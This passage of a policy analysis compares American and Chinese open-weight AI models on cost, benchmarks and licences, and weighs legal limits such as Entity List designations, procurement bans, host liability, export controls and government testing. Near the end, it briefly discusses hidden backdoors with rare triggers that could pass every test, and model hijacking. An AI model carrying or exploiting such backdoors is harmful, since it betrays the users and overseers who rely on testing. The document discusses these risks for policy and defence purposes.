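Ergo cost $1.41 per task, so Opus must have cost about $14. Counting failed attempts, each success cost about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. If an engineer has to check every attempt, Opus becomes cheaper once each check costs more than about $40, which may be less than half an hour of a senior programmer's time.

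Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Ergo on three of the seven coding tests Amazon reports and on all five tests of science, machine learning and office work. Its coding lead is clear on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 but less than a point on ProgramBench. Ergo scores higher on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones.

Moonshot may have trained more heavily on tasks like those in the public tests, which would make Amazon's private tests the better guide. But Amazon built Ergo for its own kind of work, and its engineers may have used similar tasks to decide what to improve. Either model could be the better one on another company's code.

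Ergo's price advantage over Kimi is also smaller than it looks. Its tokens cost at most half as much, but Amazon found that Ergo costs only about 10% less per task, so it probably uses considerably more tokens to finish each one.

Kimi ranks above Ergo in independent rankings. KIberblick reports that Ergo scores 38 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Raschka found that Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, a score Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, which puts Ergo about six months behind the closed frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so the gap between the best American open model and the frontier has grown since then.

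### A licence much like Moonshot's

Companies may run, change, redistribute and sell Ergo, the leading American alternative, without paying Amazon a fee. But a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a very similar clause with the same threshold, and the House chairmen cite Chinese licences like Moonshot's as a sign that terms are tightening.

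AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) points out that many hosts usually compete on price and location to serve an open-weight model, but Amazon can decide which large hosts may compete with Bedrock to serve Ergo. This could be awkward for a European company that must keep its data in the EU. KIberblick reports that Bedrock may send Ergo requests to data centres anywhere in the world, with no EU-only option. The company would have to run Ergo itself or find a host that is small or has Amazon's permission.

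### Other American models, and Mistral

Thinking Machines Lab is the other American developer close to the leading Chinese ones. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, that can also read images. The company first offered it only on Tinker, its platform for customising models, and promised to release the weights a week later under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, after outside safety testing. By 1 December Amazon was listing it among open models. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, well below Ergo's.

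Ergo scored 1,108 on one independent ranking of agent work, only four points more than Inkling 2 Small, and came fourth among open models, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Inkling was better at general chat.

Paris-based Mistral offers the main European option. It released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). In Amazon's comparison, Large 4 scored lower than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 11 of 12 tests. A European government that wants to avoid both American and Chinese models can use Large 4, but it gives up a good deal of capability.

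Amazon's comparison also covers Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra:

| Model | Amazon's private coding tasks | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA (office work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (closed, American) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Ergo (American) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small (American) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
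| GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 (French) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open (American) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (American) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independently run leaderboard, and Amazon ran most of the other tests itself. Three open models score above Opus 5.5 or within a few points of it on the public DeepSWE benchmark, but the best of them is 20 points behind it on Amazon's private tasks.

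Nemotron's scores are surprisingly low, but it scores similarly on the independent leaderboard. Its advantage is openness, because Nvidia publishes much of the training data, though not all of it, as Lambert notes. Amazon's table leaves out Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3.5. It also contains no Qwen or DeepSeek model, so it can't be used to compare Ergo with the Chinese family that developers adapt most.

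Smaller models matter more to most people who download Qwen. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a 26.4-billion-parameter American model, also under Apache 2.0, that runs on a single workstation or an Apple computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were still the most downloaded in their size classes in May. But Inkling 2 Mini is 20 gigabytes, which is too big for most phones and cheap industrial devices. Alibaba offers Qwen models of a few billion parameters or fewer for those devices.

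### Why the strongest American models stay closed

If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, hosting companies could sell access to it the same day without having paid for any of the training. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of running the model, and Anthropic would struggle to pay for the next model.

In August, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had generated this revenue. They described a fear among investors that good, cheap open models would turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for closed developers' profit margins. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was by then processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

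Amazon is in a different position because it can give a model away and still make money by running it, as Fried explains in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (2026). It also designs its own chips. Its Ergo model produces more than 400 tokens a second on the standard Bedrock service, and a version on Amazon's newest chip system can reach 2,200. Customers may run Ergo elsewhere, but they won't get that speed. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says it is unclear how easy the model will initially be to run on other hardware.

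Amazon's strategy closely resembles the one Sharma attributes to Alibaba. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model. Thinking Machines charges customers to train Inkling further on Tinker, at $1.50 or $3.00 per million tokens depending on the length of the text.

These companies have lasting reasons to publish models, but not necessarily the best models they could build. Amazon will keep selling Anthropic's models, so it makes money whichever a customer chooses. It had gone a year without releasing a model in its own Nova series before Ergo came out. Matt Wood, the cloud division's chief AI officer, told Fried that Ergo was the first product of a new "production line" and that more models would follow. For now, companies that build on Ergo have to trust Amazon to release them, much as Qwen's users have to trust Alibaba.

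### Whether Chinese developers can keep prices low

Several Chinese developers are already trying to earn more. DeepSeek and Z.ai have raised their API prices sharply, and Moonshot wants a share of what large hosts earn from K3. This suggests that they, or their investors, don't want to bear large losses indefinitely. State funds and subsidised computing could keep them going for years, but Beijing would have to keep paying, probably for several rival companies at once.

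The most capable Chinese models are no longer especially cheap. According to Artificial Analysis figures quoted by Willison, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July. That was more than other open models and only slightly less than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04. A company that chose Kimi only to save money could consider a mid-priced closed model as well as Ergo.

Amazon's prices may not last either. Nobody outside the company knows whether $1 and $3 cover its costs, and a cloud company can afford to sell a new model at a loss to attract customers.

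### Public money for open models

The House chairmen want a cheap American open model, and the signatories of Microsoft's open letter asked for more computing power for startups and researchers. Governments have already funded some open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything.

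These projects are much smaller than the commercial ones. The American grant has to last five years, but it is less than the roughly $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate it takes to train one frontier open-weight model. To compete with Kimi, a government would have to pay for a new model every few months. Amazon and Thinking Machines are already spending their own money on this, so a subsidy for another large coding model might add little.

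Public money could do more to make models open. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard open-source definition requires. Ergo's licence even forbids users from reconstructing its training data. A publicly funded developer could disclose its training data in full, so that outsiders could check what its models had learned from. It could also train very small models, or models for languages with few speakers, which are unlikely to earn a cloud company much.

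### Whether a good American model is enough

The House committees found that American companies choose Chinese models for their cost, adaptability and performance. Ergo now offers all three to companies that want a programming agent. Some buyers would also prefer an American supplier if they had a good one. Amazon says customers asked it for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Amazon has a commercial reason to say this, but Anysphere is interested in phasing out Chinese models, which suggests that the demand is real.

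Users may not need the best available model. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, argues that businesses accept weaker results and higher running costs to keep their data on their own machines. If so, being three months behind Kimi may not hurt Ergo much.

Companies that already use Chinese models are harder to win over. According to KIberblick, a company that hosts Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek itself has no compelling reason to switch. It would have to repeat its training and testing, and would probably get a slightly weaker model for most work other than coding. A company like DoorDash, which already uses many model families, could easily add Ergo without dropping its Chinese ones.

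Outside the United States, American origin is less of an attraction. An Indonesian ministry worried about another shutdown like the one in June could download either Ergo or Kimi. It would probably choose based on price, how well each model handled Indonesian, and whether it had the hardware to run them.

An American model also removes only some of the security risk. Users of Ergo need not worry that Beijing ordered a backdoor, but they still have to test how easily outsiders can hijack the model and how secure its code is. A model's origin isn't always clear-cut either. The first Inkling was trained partly on text generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

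Developers in the United States will therefore probably choose American open models for new projects before they replace many of the Chinese models already in use, and adoption abroad may be slower.

### Signs that users are moving

Counts of new derivatives would show this fairly quickly, because developers choose a base model for each new project. Qwen has accounted for at least 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face since May 2025. If its share fell well below that in the first half of 2027 and American models gained the difference, a competitive alternative would have been enough to make many developers switch. Counting small models separately would matter, because Ergo could take over most large coding projects without changing Qwen's total much.

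Knowing where the developers work would also help. If Americans switched to Ergo while Brazilians and Indonesians stayed with Qwen, concern about China would explain the change better than quality or price would. If neither group switched, the first thing to check would be whether Ergo is as good as Amazon's tests suggest. An independent laboratory could run Ergo, Inkling, Kimi and several sizes of Qwen on private tasks from companies other than Amazon, including tasks in Portuguese and Indonesian, and report the cost per successful task.

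## Whether legal limits on Chinese models would work

Legal limits cannot take back models that people have already downloaded, but the American government can still make it harder for Chinese developers to train new models, for American companies to host Chinese models, and for contractors to sell products that contain them. People often call all of these measures a "ban", although each restricts a different activity.

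| Measure | What it would do | Effect on a company already running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Require a licence to supply the developer with American goods, software or technology | None directly |
| Financial sanctions | Stop Americans from paying or doing business with the developer | Little under a permissive licence, but large hosts could lose the right to sell some models |
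| Supply-chain rule | Let the Commerce Department prohibit a foreign company's products, or a whole category of them | Could make hosting or further use illegal |
| Liability for hosts | Make hosting companies answer for harm the models cause | None, unless it sells access to others |
| Procurement ban | Stop public bodies from buying or using the models | None, unless it sells to the government |
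| Disclosure of origin | Make sellers name the models inside their products | It would have to tell its customers |
| Government testing | Give buyers public results | None, beyond better information |

### What an Entity List designation restricts

Accounts differ on whether listing a Chinese developer would stop Americans from using its models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a listing would "effectively block American access to their technology" unless the government granted a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) instead describes a restriction on American suppliers, who need hard-to-get licences to sell to the listed company.

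Stan is right about the law. A company that downloads Kimi receives something from Moonshot and sends nothing back, so it needs no export licence to run the weights, change them or sell a product built on them. It might need one to send Moonshot unpublished software, such as code it wrote to make Kimi run faster. A listing could also deter cautious companies that don't know exactly what it forbids.

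Treasury sanctions would go further, because they generally stop Americans from doing business with the company. If Moonshot were sanctioned, its American customers would have to stop using its API. The effect on downloaded models would depend on whether the licence requires dealings with the developer. A company that uses GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence needs no dealings with Z.ai, but a large host can't sell Kimi K3 without a separate agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions would probably make that agreement illegal.

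### What happened after Washington listed Z.ai

The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly using AI research to advance China's military modernisation, according to MLex. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would have no substantial impact on its business, TechCentral reported. The company also said it had all the core technology for large models itself, according to a translation by Geopolitechs.

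Since then Z.ai has released GLM-4.5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. TechCentral.ie lists Coinbase and Shopify among the users of Chinese models including GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Nvidia can't sell its best chips to Z.ai, but it was free to compress Z.ai's weights and publish the result. Z.ai can presumably download Nvidia's version, since American export rules generally exempt published software.

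The listing didn't keep Z.ai away from American models either. About a year and a half later, Z.ai was still using Claude on a large scale through fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic. The listing might not have covered this use anyway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently held that using software remotely is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred.

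So a listing does not stop a model from spreading. Z.ai's record is weaker evidence on whether a listing slows a developer down. TechCentral points out that earlier export bans already kept the most advanced Nvidia chips from the company, so the listing restricted it less than it otherwise would have. Z.ai might also have found more foreign partners without the listing. MLex expected the listing to damage business confidence and international cooperation, and companies that chose another model because of it had no reason to announce that.

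### Why Washington has held back

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Stan, citing Reuters, reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had not added them because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

Kimi K3 revived the question of legal limits in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. By mid-October it had listed no open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou. On 20 October China's commerce ministry condemned recent American sanctions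 over the "theft of trade secrets", but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether any were AI developers.

Officials had several milder options. ChinaTechNews, summarising an Axios report, lists security advisories, an executive order on liability for hosts, and draft supply-chain rules for Chinese open models. The order and the rules had stalled because some officials feared harming innovation, but several of them have since left. One source described the new approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban. It would rely on government purchasing, public warnings and the threat of listings. The joint advisory on distillation in September is consistent with this approach.

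The threat of a listing may also be more useful to the administration than an actual listing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the list, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A president who listed DeepSeek and then wanted to trade the listing away in talks with Xi Jinping would need every department on the committee to agree, and would have to pressure any that didn't.

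### Bans on government use

Governments have been readiest to restrict Chinese models on their own computers. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems within about two weeks of R1's release in January 2025, as did some American states, including Texas. The Czech government followed in July. These bans mainly addressed the risk that DeepSeek's app would send official data to China, and an IT department can enforce that part of a ban by blocking the app and website.

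The American federal ban is more ambitious. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's models and technology developed using them (Slashdot, *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use*, 2026). The order is dated 24 July, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026), but the department made it public only on 19 October. The department cited the risk to sensitive information but did not specify the threats. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that private use remains legal and that other companies' products that contain DeepSeek will be hard to track.

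Two proposals in Congress would widen the federal ban beyond DeepSeek. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on those models, with limited exceptions, such as for security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Neither proposal had become law when Zhou described them in mid-October.

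The defence bill also covers models "substantially" derived from a restricted model, including through further training, compression or distillation. Nvidia's compressed GLM-5.2 and Thomson Reuters' Qwen-based Thomson-1 would clearly count. Thinking Machines' first Inkling model is harder to classify, because text from Kimi K2.5 played only a small part in its training. If "substantially" is read broadly enough to include Inkling, the Pentagon could lose access to a good American open model.

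Zhou expects some companies that serve the government to use fewer Chinese models across all their products. That seems likely, since maintaining a separate version of a product for federal customers is expensive.

None of these bans will work well if agencies don't know which models are inside the software they buy. The "AI bill of materials" that the House chairmen recommend would help. Some vendors would get it wrong, particularly if they had bought a model from someone who had renamed it. But a company usually knows which model it started from, so declaring it truthfully would take little effort.

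Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that labels on services that use Chinese models would be meaningless without public test results. A clinic couldn't judge from a label whether its scheduling software is safe, but it would know from the label that it needs to act if researchers later find a backdoor in Qwen.

### Making hosts responsible

The stalled executive order would have required American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone later compromised them. Customers now carry most of this risk. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Just Security, models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

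It is sensible to give some responsibility to companies that host models, because they can filter requests, watch for abuse and test a model once on behalf of thousands of customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also argues that companies providing access to models are often the best placed to act.

If the law required cloud companies to guarantee that the Chinese models they host are secure, careful companies would probably stop offering them, because nobody can yet prove that a large model has no backdoor. Some customers would then host the models themselves, while those without the hardware might use DeepSeek's own API, which would send their data to China. A duty to run specified tests and install filters would avoid much of this problem, since a host could show that it had complied.

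### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work "at the right chokepoints" even with open-weight models. American controls on model weights have not targeted published models. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by Perkins Coie, explains that the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 required licences to export closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but left out open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

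Legal limits would probably work best on computing power, which developers need before they have anything to publish. Kratsios has said that Moonshot got advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand, according to Just Security. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted against the second route on 16 November 2026. Its new rule, which took effect immediately, requires data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing because the department sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted to other users.

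The rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are and telling the truth about it. Enforcement has been slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Chip controls therefore face the same diplomatic pressure as Entity List designations.

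The US could also restrict access to American models, since Chinese developers train on their answers. The Commerce Department restricted access on 12 June, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown points out that this treated API access as subject to export law, contrary to the department's past position, so the legal basis is uncertain. The order was also far too broad for the purpose, since even Americans lost access. A rule aimed at named developers would do less damage, but they already use false accounts, and Anthropic's technical defences may achieve more than a licence requirement would.

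Critics doubt the whole approach. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy to think that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead, and Truth on the Market has called for Washington to drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. Chinese models got within a few months of the frontier despite four years of chip controls, but this doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Moonshot ran so short of computing power in July that it turned away new users. In late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that Chinese developers were in trouble because both Washington and American AI companies were putting pressure on them. It is too early to see any effect on their models, because the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out before the November rule.

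Khawam's argument is strongest for future frontier models. Chip controls do little to limit the small Qwen models that account for most downloads of Chinese models. They also don't help a company worried about dependence, because if the controls work, they will delay the new versions the company is counting on.

### Testing first and restricting later

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy, proposes that CAISI routinely test Chinese models and publish the results. The government and American developers would turn the tests into standards, and Washington would then restrict models based on the results. The author thinks $60 million a year would pay for the testing. Models can be assessed quickly. CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement. But when CAISI tested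 DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, the Commerce Department held back the results for months.

The standards would start out voluntary because the agency that houses CAISI can't make its guidelines binding, though the government often does so later by writing them into contracts. For binding restrictions, the proposal relies on the department's supply-chain powers, which could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. The department used these powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024 and against Chinese software and hardware in internet-connected cars in January 2025.

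Both precedents fit DeepSeek's API much better than a self-hosted copy of Qwen. Kaspersky's software had privileged access to customers' computers, and Russian law obliged the company to help the intelligence services. DeepSeek also receives customers' data and answers to a government with similar powers. Alibaba has no such access to the machines on which Airbnb runs Qwen, so the US government would have to base its case on what the weights might contain.

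Courts might also treat self-hosted models differently from apps like TikTok. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale mainly because of the data the app collected about Americans, but the developer of a self-hosted model collects none. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

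The proposal also overstates what tests can show. It lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, but a model whose backdoor has a rare trigger could pass every test. It also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards, although GLM-5.2 did fairly well in CAISI's hijacking tests. If a Chinese model and an American open model both failed and the government restricted only the Chinese one, it would struggle to argue that it had based the decision on the evidence.

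Even so, this is a better plan than an immediate ban. Public results would help buyers in Jakarta and São Paulo as well as in Washington, even if no restriction followed. They would also let the government set different rules for different models, as the large differences between Chinese models in security tests suggest it should. The author does worry that selective limits would struggle to separate ordinary uses from critical ones, because code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor. Security tests on the contractor's code would catch more flaws than a rule about which model the start-up could use would prevent, since American models write vulnerable code too.

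### What limits would cost American users

How much a company would be hurt by losing Chinese models depends on what it uses them for. TechCentral.ie reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money. A year ago, a company like that might have had to go back to a much more expensive closed model. Now it could try Inkling 2 Small or, for programming, Ergo. Companies that run very small Qwen models on phones or factory equipment have fewer American replacements.

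For many companies, the labor needed to switch models would cost more than any difference in price. If three engineers earning $200,000 a year spent six months replacing one embedded model, as DoorDash feared it might need to, their wages alone would come to $300,000. A large company can absorb that, but it might put a small vendor with one product out of business.

A long notice period would make compliance considerably cheaper, because most companies replace or upgrade their models every year or two anyway. The connected-car rule gave manufacturers until the 2027 model year to remove Chinese software and until 2030 for hardware. A supply-chain rule for AI could also phase in its limits, with shorter deadlines for power companies and hospitals than for a shop that uses a model to sort customer emails.

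Some drawbacks would remain no matter how slowly the government moved. Competitors abroad could keep using Kimi and Qwen, American developers would have fewer models to learn from, and security teams, unless exempted, would lose a fallback for when closed models refuse to help. Restricting only Chinese apps and APIs would avoid nearly all of these drawbacks and still stop the most direct flow of data to China.
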